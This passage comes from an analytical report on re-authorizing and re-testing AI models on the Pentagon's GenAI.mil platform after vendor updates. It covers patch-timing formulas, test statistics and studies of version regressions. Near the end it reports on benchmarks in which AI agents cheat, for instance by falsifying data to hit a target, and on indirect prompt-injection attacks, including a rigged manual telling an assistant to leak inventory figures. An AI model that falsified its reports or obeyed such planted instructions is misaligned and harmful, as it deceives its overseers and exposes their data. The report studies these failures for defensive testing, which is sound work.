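These sentences are open to interpretation. DoD refers to adding a model, but a vendor that replaces version 5.4 with version 5.6 could call that either an addition or maintenance. The guide also sets no threshold for a change in risk posture. The program has to test the new model to find out whether the risk has changed, so it cannot use "no change in risk" as a reason to skip the tests.

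The guide's appendix adds change-management controls, under which teams should test, validate and document each change and analyze its effect on security in an environment separate from the live system. For AI development, DoD lists both retaining previous configurations, which makes a rollback possible, and removing previous software versions, which prevents anyone from using an old version with known flaws. A team that follows both has to decide how long to keep the old model available, and the right period probably depends on why the team replaced it.

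Most of this is guidance. Every DoD system needs an authorization, but the services and agencies may choose how to implement the guide, and they select the controls from its appendix that they consider appropriate and feasible. DoD does not apply the guide retroactively to systems in operation, though it wants owners to use it for updates and upgrades where they can.

### Five changes to the spare-parts assistant

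Suppose the spare-parts assistant runs on a commercial model and has a conventional ATO at IL5. Unlike a cATO, this does not allow the program to release updates freely. The program makes five changes over one year.

When the platform operator patches a vulnerability in the server's operating system, the program does not need to repeat Assess Only, because the model's weights stay the same and DoD wants system owners to apply patches for the vulnerabilities that U.S. Cyber Command announces. DoD's rule on retesting the model after a serious finding does not specify how much to retest. It also does not clearly cover a routine update to the software library that splits manuals into searchable passages, though such an update could change the assistant's answers more than an urgent fix to the operating system.

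If users complain that an AI assistant refuses to answer too often, an administrator might delete its standing instruction never to guess a part number. DoD describes a model as an algorithm and a data set. Standing instructions are neither, and the guide's list of evidence does not include them. The host system's ordinary change controls should still apply, because the instructions are part of its configuration. But the program has to recognize that the deletion deserves a security analysis, and an administrator may not think of a text edit that way.

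Ordinary users on GenAI.mil write such instructions all the time. Google's Agent Designer lets them create agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, by describing them in everyday language. Users had built more than 100,000 agents by April 2026. Nextgov reported that these agents are authorized to operate at IL5. They presumably get this authorization from the platform, since no office could examine 100,000 agents individually.

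When a vendor makes a minor update to its model, such as replacing version 5.4 with version 5.6, and the model's source, the contract and the servers stay the same, the program can reuse part of its evidence. It usually doesn't need a new authorization. It should still scan the new version, and DoD's supply chain guidance calls for a new check when a vendor releases updated functions.

When a model is updated, it is hard to judge how much of the old test evidence still applies. Vendors choose their own version numbers, and a small increase in the number does not guarantee a small change in behavior. The update may also change every agent that runs on the model, even if the agents' builders have changed nothing. A defense official told Nextgov that the military version of ChatGPT runs in an environment built to be separate from the commercial product. That should allow the department to test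 a new version before users receive it.

OpenAI also states that it keeps data from GenAI.mil inside the government environment and does not use it to improve its public or commercial models. This protects military information, but it probably means OpenAI learns less about where its models fail on military tasks. The program therefore cannot count on OpenAI's tests to detect that a new version handles part numbers worse than the previous one.

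When a program switches to another vendor's model, almost all the evidence about the model is out of date, because its source, training background and tests have changed. DoD's route is still Assess Only, provided the host system stays within its authorization. If the new model runs on the competitor's cloud, that cloud also needs an authorization, and the change affects much more than the model. The official again decides whether the switch alters the risk posture, and would need a good explanation for not asking for a new decision.

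Programs do not always choose when to replace a model. The Pentagon had planned to offer Anthropic's Claude on GenAI.mil, but the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and in August a federal judge ruled the designation illegal, DefenseScoop reported. A program that relied on Claude had to plan for a replacement on a schedule unrelated to test results.

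Hegseth's memo calls for modular designs that let programs replace parts at commercial speed. Such designs make it easier to plug in another vendor's model, but they do little to show whether the new model interprets a mechanic's question in the same way.

The assistant may gain more data or new rights without any change to the model, such as access to stock figures for an entire region and the right to submit orders that it could previously only draft. Assess Only does not obviously apply to such a change, but other rules do. If the order system is outside the authorization boundary, the program has to revise the written security agreement between the two systems, which must describe what the assistant may do there. For the stock figures, DoD wants cybersecurity staff, data owners and classification authorities to discuss what someone could learn by combining them. The authorizing official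 may then move the system to a different impact level.

Permission to submit orders probably makes the strongest case of the five for a new authorization, because a wrong answer can then cause a wrong delivery. But DoD's sentence about changed risk is in a passage on adding models, and a program manager whose model hasn't changed might not look there.

GenAI.mil has already gone through a milder change of this type. On June 26, 2026, DoW began connecting the platform, starting with Gemini Enterprise, to data from GAMECHANGER, a search engine for policy documents. These documents are much less sensitive than regional stock figures, but users could still get different answers from the same model the next day.

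### What acquisition rules leave out

An authorizing official can examine only the evidence that a program has planned to collect, and much of that planning happens under the department's purchasing rules. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) of Purdue University studied whether these rules are specific enough for AI. They focused on the Software Acquisition Pathway, which the department requires for software-intensive programs. A program first writes its strategies for testing, cybersecurity and support in a planning phase, then builds and releases the software in an execution phase.

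Lugo and Davis invented two purchasing programs, one for an AI tool and one for conventional software. They divided each program into steps and followed these through the documents, decisions and reviews of the planning phase. At each step, they judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for the things that make AI different, including the role of training data, models that change over time, and behavior that varies from one input to the next.

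The pathway handled modular development and general cybersecurity well. It gave weak or no direction on governing training data, tracing a model's history, deciding when to retrain a model and managing drift, the loss of performance when a model's inputs or surroundings change. Supplemental documents filled some of these gaps, but each program office has to find and interpret them itself, which Lugo and Davis expect offices to do inconsistently. They recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway and changing the standard planning documents.

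A test strategy written in the planning phase may govern releases for years. If it does not say what to do when the model changes, the office could easily process a replacement model as an ordinary software release, and the pipeline's scanners would not detect whether the new model's answers were worse.

The study's programs are fictional, so it shows what the documents provide, not what any office has done. It also covers only planning, and most model updates come later. Its list of principal documents, a snapshot from November 2025, leaves out DoD's AI cybersecurity guide, which fills part of the gap on evidence for new models. An office that used the guide would be better prepared than the one in the scenario. But an office that followed only the purchasing rules might not find the guide, which somewhat supports the complaint about scattered guidance.

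### Allied and civilian guidance

The NSA and cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States gave a firmer answer in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). They advise organizations to run a full evaluation of a new or different version of a model before redeploying it, to check that accuracy, performance and security are within acceptable limits. The advice makes no exception for minor versions, so it would cover the step from 5.4 to 5.6 as well as the switch to a competitor.

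A few months earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, its American counterpart and other partners published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) for developers. The guidelines note that changes to data, models or prompts can alter a system's behavior, and suggest treating major updates like new versions. This covers the deletion of the order never to guess, which DoD's guide does not mention. The guidelines also encourage developers to help users evaluate changes, for instance by giving them early access to a new version. The Gemini preview on GenAI.mil could serve that purpose if the department used those weeks to compare the two versions on its own tasks.

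In its memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) encourages agencies to write contracts that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components to a product the agency has bought. Lugo and Davis list the memo among the documents that defense buyers may use, but it excludes AI for national security systems, which limits its reach in the military. Even where a contract requires notice, this gives the customer time to run tests but doesn't oblige anyone to run them.

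None of this guidance binds a military program the way an authorization decision does. The allied advice is still useful because it separates evaluating a model from authorizing a system. A program can test a new version thoroughly under Assess Only and keep its existing ATO.

### Fast approval or full reassessment

The best argument for fast approval is that old models carry risks too. Attackers have had longer to study them, and a newer version may resist attacks better. If a vendor releases a model every two months, a review that takes Stanley's maximum of two years would approve a model a dozen versions behind. Users who find the official tool much weaker than the public one may also be tempted to paste military information into the latter.

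A full reassessment would also repeat a lot of work unrelated to the model. For example, a model update doesn't change the spare-parts assistant's firewalls or account rules. Stanley also hopes to save time on paperwork. Edwards reported that the department is testing AI agents that would automate parts of the ATO process, including some of the compliance documents that people now type by hand. This could shorten the wait without removing any tests, as long as someone checks that the documents describe the system correctly.

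Supporters of full reassessment can reply that the official accepted the risk of a version that is no longer running. A small regression also matters more when half a million people use the tool every day. The official who must decide whether the risk has changed works for a department that calls ATOs blockers and buys models for their speed, which makes "no change in risk posture" the convenient answer.

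The 30-day target increases the pressure because the 30 days start when the vendor releases the model to the public. Delivery, installation, security tests and the official's review must all fit within that period. If delivery takes three weeks, the testers have about one week left, and the memo does not extend the deadline for them.

Much of this disagreement is about authorization, but testing matters more. A program could prepare several hundred questions about spare parts with known answers and run them on every new version, probably within a day. It would not need a new authorization to operate (ATO) for this. It is harder to decide when the authorizing official should have to review the results before users get the model.

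The assistant's permissions seem a better basis for that decision than the vendor's version number. When the assistant only answers questions, a mechanic can notice a strange part number and check it. Once it submits orders by itself, the same mistake goes straight to a warehouse, so even a minor version deserves the official's attention.

The department may also have reason to skip some updates. Hegseth wants the "latest and greatest" models, but Stanley warned in September 2026 that the department lacked computing capacity and had to choose models of the right size for each task. A small model that already gets the part numbers right may still meet the logistics command's needs after its vendor has released three newer versions.

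## What mathematical models say about how often to update

Hegseth set his 30-day target to keep up in what he regards as a race. Researchers who study software patches have instead tried to calculate the right delay by weighing the harm of updating too early against that of updating too late. Nearly all of them had security patches for ordinary software in mind, so their results apply better to the servers that run the spare-parts assistant than to the AI model itself.

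### The best day to install a patch

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, argued that administrators who put off installing patches were often making a rational choice. A new patch may be defective, but each day that other users run it without trouble makes this less likely. Each day also gives attackers more time to build and share tools that exploit the flaw. The expected cost of installing therefore falls while the expected cost of waiting rises, and the best day is the first one on which

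In one mathematical model, a patch is worth installing when its expected cost is no higher than the expected cost of a break-in. The expected cost of the patch is the cost of installing it, plus the chance that it is bad multiplied by the cost of recovering from a bad patch. The expected cost of a break-in is the chance of one multiplied by the cost of recovering from it.

Suppose installing a patch takes almost no work, and a break-in takes ten times as much work to clean up as a bad patch. A patch with a 10 percent chance of being bad is then worth installing once the chance of a break-in reaches 1 percent.

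Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities to estimate how the risk of a bad patch falls over time. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of the vulnerabilities and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or about 18 percent. Half of the defects were discovered within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days. The curve of remaining risk bent at about 10 days and again at about 30, so the researchers recommended installing patches about 10 or 30 days after release.

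The 10- and 30-day figures cover only one side of the inequality. They are based on how soon people noticed 20 defective patches. They don't account for how soon attackers struck, because the chance of a break-in differs so much between sites that the researchers left each administrator to estimate it.

In a footnote, Beattie and colleagues admit that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, because somebody has to install the patch first and find the defects. A program office that waits 30 days to install a patch for a commercial operating system can learn from the defects that millions of other users find. It learns nothing by delaying a patch for its own ordering software, because nobody else runs it. A commercial AI model falls in between. Public users will soon expose crashes and embarrassing answers, but they are less likely to expose errors about aircraft parts,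 because few of them ask about them.

Vendors face a similar choice about when to publish a patch. Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* summarizes a 2009 model in which vulnerability discoveries cluster shortly after a product's release. As the patch is delayed, losses from attacks grow and losses from inadequate testing shrink. Their sum is a U-shaped curve, so releasing the patch as early as possible is not always best. *Security Patch Management* treats the vendor and the customer as players in a game, each with its own costs. The department and its AI suppliers are in that position. A vendor decides how often there is a new model to install but bears little of the loss when a unit receives the wrong part.

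Installation is also more disruptive in a large organization. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams point out that patching tens or hundreds of thousands of devices makes systems less available to the people who need them. *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* compares policies based on elapsed time with policies based on the severity of the missing patches. Some policies were never the best choice, and none was best for every system. The best choice depended largely on the cost of preparing an update and interrupting work, which suggests that a ship and a cloud platform should follow different schedules even for the same patch.

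### A worked example

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose people discover L flaws a year in the software around the spare-parts assistant. The team releases an update every T days, after a review that takes R days. On average, a flaw waits half an interval for the next update and then R days for the review, so open flaws account for L(T/2 + R) days a year. The team makes 365/T releases a year. If each has a probability p of introducing a harmful fault that lasts D days, these faults add another (365/T)pD days. The yearly total, in flaw-days, is about

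L(T/2 + R) + (365/T)pD

and it is lowest when T is the square root of 730pD/L.

If there are 12 flaws a year, each release has a 10 percent chance of introducing a harmful fault, and that fault takes 30 days to find and fix, the best interval between releases is about 13.5 days. At that interval, new faults and the wait for releases each contribute 81 flaw-days a year, for a total of 162, excluding review time.

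The length of the review does not affect the best interval, but it greatly affects the total. A 90-day review adds 12 × 90 = 1,080 flaw-days. The team would also have six or seven releases under review at once, which an office with few assessors could hardly manage. If the office reviews one release at a time, the interval grows to at least 90 days and the yearly total rises to about 1,630 flaw-days.

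A review should catch some faults. If it caught all of them, the team could safely release every day, and each flaw would wait little longer than the review takes. With a review of R days, twelve flaws would add up to about 12R flaw-days, which is less than the 162 without a review only if the review takes less than about 13 days.

That conclusion depends on counting a day with a new fault as no worse than a day with an open flaw. A fault that sends wrong parts to a unit in combat may be far worse. Once a day with a new fault counts as much as about 45 days with an open flaw, even a 90-day review can be worthwhile, provided it catches every fault. Two officials could therefore agree on every probability in the formula and still disagree about the review.

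### Small releases and whole models

Supporters of frequent updates usually argue that p is not fixed. A release with two days of work contains fewer changes that can go wrong than one with two months. When something does break, the developers have fewer changes to search, so they probably fix the fault sooner.

If the risk of a release is proportional to the amount of work in it, halving the interval between releases halves the risk of each one. Twice as many releases then cause the same total number of faults, while flaws wait half as long for a fix. On that assumption, the team should release as often as it can. The table compares the two assumptions, using the same invented numbers and leaving out review time.

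| Days between releases | Flaw-days a year if every release has a 10% risk | Flaw-days a year if the risk shrinks with the release (10% at 13.5 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,101 | 87 |
| 7 | 198 | 123 |
| 13.5 | 162 | 162 |
| 30 | 217 | 261 |
| 90 | 552 | 621 |

If the risk is fixed, any interval between one week and one month comes within about a third of the best result, so the team does not need precise estimates. Daily releases are the worst choice in the table if the risk is fixed but the best if it shrinks, so the most important thing to measure is how small releases affect risk.

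Ordinary software probably falls in between, because releasing even a small change carries some fixed risk. A server may fail to restart, or an administrator may install the wrong file. If that fixed risk is 1 percent and the rest shrinks as releases get smaller, the best interval is a little over four days.

Customers can't always choose small releases, either. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) notes that vendors often combine security fixes with new features, so a customer who wants only the fix must install the whole package now, install it later or skip it.

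A new AI model is an extreme case of this. The program cannot install version 5.6 a tenth at a time. All the weights arrive together, and any kind of answer may change. So p may stay roughly the same however often the program updates the model, and it may be higher than for a patch. Suppose a new model has a 50 percent chance of causing a harmful regression that lasts 30 days, and users discover only three flaws a year that a new model would fix. The formula gives a best interval of about 60 days. It could therefore make sense to update an assistant's servers and its model on very different schedules.

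Versions released two months apart plausibly differ less than versions released two years apart, as a vendor might argue, if the vendor has only given the same base model some extra training. But the program can't tell from the release dates whether that is the case, so it still has to test.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that attackers don't react to what defenders do, but real attackers do. Once a vendor publishes a patch, attackers can compare it with the old version to locate the flaw. A day's delay may therefore be much more dangerous after publication than before it, and a long review of a patch that is already public falls entirely in the more dangerous period.

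*VulnGym* (2026) simulates a defender who patches a network in regular cycles while facing advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers who stay in a network for a long time. The time needed for a fix starts from a baseline for one machine and rises depending on the type of vulnerability and the number of machines affected. A flaw on every server therefore takes the longest to remove and gives an intruder the most places to go. Each organization sets these values from its own patching records, so the results can help it compare policies for its own network but don't provide one update interval that suits every organization.

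Flaws also differ in how much harm they do, but the formula weights them all equally, whether any outsider can exploit them or they only make the assistant print a table badly. The hybrid policies in *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* combine several measures instead of relying on elapsed time or severity alone.

The value of D is especially doubtful for an AI model. People notice a crashed server within minutes, but they might not notice for a year that a model confuses similar part numbers slightly more often than before. If harmful faults last 365 days instead of 30, the best interval in the original example grows from 13.5 days to about 47. A program that is bad at noticing regressions therefore has reason to update less often, and better monitoring would let it update more often at the same risk.

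### How many tests each version needs

Testing before release can lower p, but even a perfect test result only limits how high the failure rate could be. If a new version of the assistant has a true failure rate of q, the chance that it answers n questions without a mistake is (1 − q)ⁿ. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, statisticians rule out any q that would make this chance less than 5 percent, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

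With 300 clean answers, a program can conclude that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean answers, or about 47,000 tests if the model makes one mistake. If the half a million people who use GenAI.mil almost every day each asked one question, a failure rate of 1 percent would produce 5,000 wrong answers a day, compared with 50 at 1 in 10,000. A few hundred questions about spare parts would reveal a serious regression but would miss a rare one.

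The count of checked answers starts again with every version, so a program that gets a new model every two months would have to check 180,000 answers a year. Computers can produce that many answers quickly enough, but someone also has to know the correct answers. The program can reuse its questions as long as nobody has adjusted the model to pass them. Once engineers have fixed the failures from the first run, a second run without failures on the same questions is much weaker evidence.

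The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the questions users ask. A program could make 30,000 questions by inserting part numbers from the stock database into 100 sentence patterns. But if the model tends to fail on a whole pattern at once, those questions are closer to 100 independent tests than to 30,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) address this problem with conservative Bayesian methods.

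In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a belief about the software's failure rate and revises it as test results come in. Few assessors can justify one exact starting belief, so Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a collection of starting beliefs and calculate the worst-case chance that the software will keep running without failure. An official who wants a cautious answer can use that figure without claiming to know more than the evidence supports.

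Some of these methods also count an old version's record as evidence for a new one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* describes earlier work on "improvement arguments," which support a claim about a new system with evidence that it improves on the one it replaces. This could greatly reduce the testing needed, but someone first has to justify the belief that the new version is no worse. That is fairly easy when a patch changes one line of code and hard when a vendor replaces billions of weights.

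### When evidence carries over to the next version

Aviation and nuclear engineers set out such justifications in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and proposes reusable patterns of argument for AI, including one for systems that keep changing. The main claim in that pattern is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U." To support it, the developer shows that the update followed a controlled procedure, compares the new version with the old one and checks that safety indicators stay within preset limits. An audit trail records who approved the result.

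The pattern requires that a new version show no statistically significant degradation from the previous one, but small tests rarely produce significant differences. If the old model gets 4 out of 200 questions wrong and the new one gets 8 wrong, the observed error rate has doubled, but the difference isn't statistically significant. A team could therefore pass more easily by testing less. Lee and colleagues use a better standard elsewhere in the paper, where the team decides in advance how large a decline it can accept and the test must rule out anything worse.

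Even that standard can fail over a series of updates. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the one before, 12 updates could make the assistant 12 points worse without failing any comparison. To prevent this, the program should also compare each version with a fixed baseline, such as the version the authorizing official originally approved.

The baseline needs scrutiny too. In many of the safety cases that Lee and colleagues reviewed, developers claimed their system was no worse than another without establishing how safe the other one was. In Lee and colleagues' own case study, an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers of government tenders. In trials with 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8 percent with the AI, compared with 3.0 percent for two humans. These results support the claim that the new arrangement is about as consistent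 as the old one, but they don't establish that either picks the right supplier, since two reviewers can agree and both be wrong.

Developers also argue that a new system is safe because a similar one has been. Lee and colleagues warn that this argument gets weaker the more the two systems differ in architecture or context. Test results for version 5.4 would be better evidence about that version with a new chat window than about version 5.6.

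The Pentagon's CDAO has helped develop a similar approach for military AI. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose that each program state its claims about a system, collect evidence for them and plan how to keep that evidence valid in service. The program must reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when it identifies possible new risks. However, the framework lets each program decide what triggers a reassessment and how much risk is acceptable. Programs could easily come to interpret "major" as loosely as they already interpret "significant" under the RMF.

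### Rerunning only the affected tests

If a safety case records which evidence supports which claim, a computer can work out what an update has invalidated. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to a car that parks itself. The researchers divided the safety requirement, that the car must not collide with a pedestrian while moving, into smaller claims about the requirements, the object detector, the path planner, the controls and the car as a whole. They wrote these claims as logical rules and linked them to tools that could produce the evidence. One tool searches simulated drives for situations in which the car fails.

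The Evidential Tool Bus finds the claims affected by a change and reruns only the tools used to support them. A retrained object detector would need new evidence about perception and new simulations of the whole car, but the evidence about the path planner could stay the same. The method saves much less work when the requirements change, because almost every other claim depends on them. The results are preliminary and come from tests on only one system.

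The German research institute fortiss develops the tool. Its *Case study Certibus* reports connecting 12 analysis tools and more than 50 evidence requirements, with the tool keeping the evidence up to date. Its *Evidential Tool Bus* adds that several organizations can contribute to the same safety case by exchanging claims and evidence securely. That would suit the spare-parts assistant, since its vendor, platform operator and program office each hold part of the evidence.

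Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, also from fortiss, want to use the method for military systems (*Software-Defined Defence*, 2026). They argue that when one module changes, only the arguments it affects should be reassessed, with a timestamped record after each patch. They rate the method as validated only in civilian settings. They propose that defense companies and certification authorities demonstrate the full process between 2027 and 2029.

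If automated reruns cut the review of ordinary patches in the worked example from 90 days to 2, the yearly total would fall from about 1,240 flaw-days to fewer than 190. Automated reruns would save less when the program replaces the assistant's model. Nearly every claim about the assistant's answers depends on the model's weights, so the program would have to repeat almost all of its tests of those answers.

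## What experiments show about changes between model versions

In the worked example, the 50 percent chance of a harmful regression from a new model was a guess. Researchers have measured what changed between many pairs of model versions. They nearly always used civilian tasks, so their results are a better guide to what a program should test than to how often the spare-parts assistant would fail.

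### Correct answers that disappear

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. One task was to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 percent to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 percent to 76 percent. The June version of GPT-4 answered "not prime" almost every time, which was correct for half the numbers and would have earned a nearly perfect score on a test set without primes.

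A new version can also break the software that uses its output. Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's solutions to 50 programming problems straight to an automatic judge. In March, 52 percent of the solutions ran, but in June only 10 percent did, because the new version wrapped its code in extra formatting marks. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70 percent of the June solutions passed, so the code itself had improved. If the spare-parts assistant changed in the same way, it might pick the right part more often and still send orders that the order form could not read.

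Newer models show the same pattern. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public questions: 500 on graduate-level knowledge, 100 on olympiad mathematics and 300 on following precise instructions. They asked each model every question 50 times, because a model may answer correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. They counted performance on a question as worse only if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance could not explain the drop.

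| Upgrade | Questions | Change in average score (points) | Questions that got better | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
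| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The first upgrade raised the average score on every question set, but in each set the new version answered some questions worse than the old one had. In the second upgrade, nearly all of the decline in the instruction-following score came from formatting. When Xu and Wu rescored the same answers with a program that was more tolerant of formatting differences, the drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04.

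Xu and Wu did not test the Terra variants of these models, which ChatGPT Mil uses. They also chose question sets on which the models often gave mixed results, since a question that every model always passes or always fails can't reveal a change. A mechanic's questions are mostly easier, so the assistant would probably lose a smaller share of its correct answers than the tested models did.

An office that asks each question only once can identify changes much less reliably. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small models in which testing with single answers missed 42 percent of the questions on which the model's behavior had really changed and wrongly flagged 25 percent of those on which it had not. But with fifty repetitions, a set of 300 questions about spare parts would need 15,000 answers for every new version.

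Retesting only the answers most likely to go wrong would take less work, but nobody has found a reliable way to pick them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families on six benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, differences between the two versions' probabilities worked better. Combining the signs rarely beat the best single one.

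Going back to an old version can also cause regressions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Under one scoring method, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the old model's correct judgments, while moving back lost 21.8 percent of the new model's. A program that rolls back a faulty model should therefore expect new complaints, especially from users who rely on the newer model.

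A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same model name. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed. In a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that one piece of generated database code passed every check one day and failed one check the next. GenAI.mil's separate environment should protect against such changes, provided someone there controls which version runs.

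A control gate could catch formatting failures with little effort. The pipeline can feed the new version's answers to a copy of the order form and count the rejections. It can also compare the answers with a stored set of correct ones, provided it lists every question that got worse rather than relying on the average score. But this comparison would miss regressions on any kind of question that nobody thought to include.

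### Refusals and broken rules

Results on refusals are mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models controlling a robotic health attendant and found that newer Claude and GPT models broke safety rules less often than older ones. The trend was weaker for Gemini and Qwen. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases in two phases, using both text and images, and found that the success rate of attacks rose by 8 percent for later GPT models and 10 percent for later Claude models, but fell for the Pixtral and Qwen families.

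*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found less change between versions. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, for example, the rate of unnecessary refusals on a set of prompts about demographic groups rose only from 6.6 percent to 8.6 percent. The results of these studies can all be correct because their tests were so different. A vendor's general statement that its new version is safer is therefore weak evidence that it is safer for any particular task.

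*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) is the most relevant experiment for tools that can take actions. In each of its 40 scenarios, a model has a computer, a performance target and rules that conflict with the target. The model can either report that it missed the target or cheat, for instance by falsifying data. Each scenario comes in two wordings, one that requires the result and one that only rewards it.

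The researchers ran nine newer models and their predecessors through the same scenarios. The newer model broke the rules less often in five pairs and more often in four. Three of the families have products on GenAI.mil:

- GPT went from 6.3 percent of runs with version 5.1 to 21.2 percent with version 5.5.
- Grok went from 40.0 percent with version 4.1 to 62.8 percent with version 4.20.
- Gemini Pro went from 55.6 percent with version 3.0 to 43.8 percent with version 3.1.

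Only the increases for GPT and Grok were clearly larger than chance would explain. The drop for Gemini could be due to chance, although its violations also became less severe. GenAI.mil's update to Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore have made the platform's agents somewhat more honest.

The percentages don't predict how often these models would cheat at work, because the scenarios are artificial and other AI models judged the results without human checks. Small changes of setting also had large effects. Models manipulated the data in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5 percent of runs in a nearly identical scenario about a grant application. To test for this kind of behavior, a military program would have to write scenarios about its own work, because vulnerability scans and factual questions would not detect it. In one such scenario, an assistant might have to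 close 95 percent of parts requests within two days and be able to mark an unfilled order as delivered.

A single update can improve one kind of refusal and weaken another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model refused 95.1 percent of malicious coding requests, compared with 91.2 percent for Opus 4.7. But when Opus 4.8 could operate a computer, it refused only 81.7 percent of harmful tasks, down from 89.3 percent for Opus 4.7. More refusals are not always better for a military tool, because many legitimate military requests sound harmful. A military program therefore has to decide which requests the assistant should refuse before it can test whether a new version is better.

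### Resistance to attack

A prompt injection is a hostile instruction hidden in something a model reads. For example, a rigged parts manual might tell an AI assistant to send inventory figures to an outside address. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models this way. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5 percent and 8.5 percent. A model's family and training mattered more to its vulnerability than its general ability did.

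New versions are often harder to attack. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), hidden instructions succeeded 20.6 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.1 percent against Sonnet 4.5. *INFUSE* (2026) reports attack success rates of 26.3 percent for GPT-5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.4, but the small GPT-5 Nano had a lower rate than both.

Progress in resisting attacks was uneven across three consecutive versions of Claude Opus. Anthropic tested the models while they operated a computer, using an automated attacker that made 200 attempts on each of 14 test cases. With reasoning mode on and no added safeguards, 0.46 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7 and 7.14 percent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic then reported 0.54 percent for Opus 5.

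A customer who installed every release immediately would have taken on the weakness in Opus 4.8 but soon removed it with the next update. A customer who installed Opus 4.8 and then waited months for a review of its successor would have been less secure because of the delay, since these attacks breached the older model 13 times as often as the newer one. That customer would have been better off skipping Opus 4.8, but only a test could have shown that.

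Filters and other safeguards around the model can matter more than the version. When the models used a web browser without added safeguards, 31.5 percent of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.7 percent against Opus 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, the rates were 0.08 percent and zero. A program that can't replace its model soon may therefore get most of the benefit by updating its filters. Safeguards don't always protect this well, however. Anthropic wrote that they closed the gap between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in practice, but in its computer-use tests with safeguards, 0.61 percent of attacks still succeeded against Opus 4.7 and 5.11 percent against Opus 4.8.

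Results for a vendor's top model may not apply to its cheaper ones. Anthropic reports results from an injection benchmark developed with the American and British governments' AI testing institutes. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.8 percent of the time against GPT-5.5, 20.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4 percent against GPT-5.6 Terra, the cheaper version planned for ChatGPT Mil. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and it tested OpenAI's public service, which may have different safeguards from the military one. Still, the department would be unwise to rely on Sol's test results when it installs Terra.

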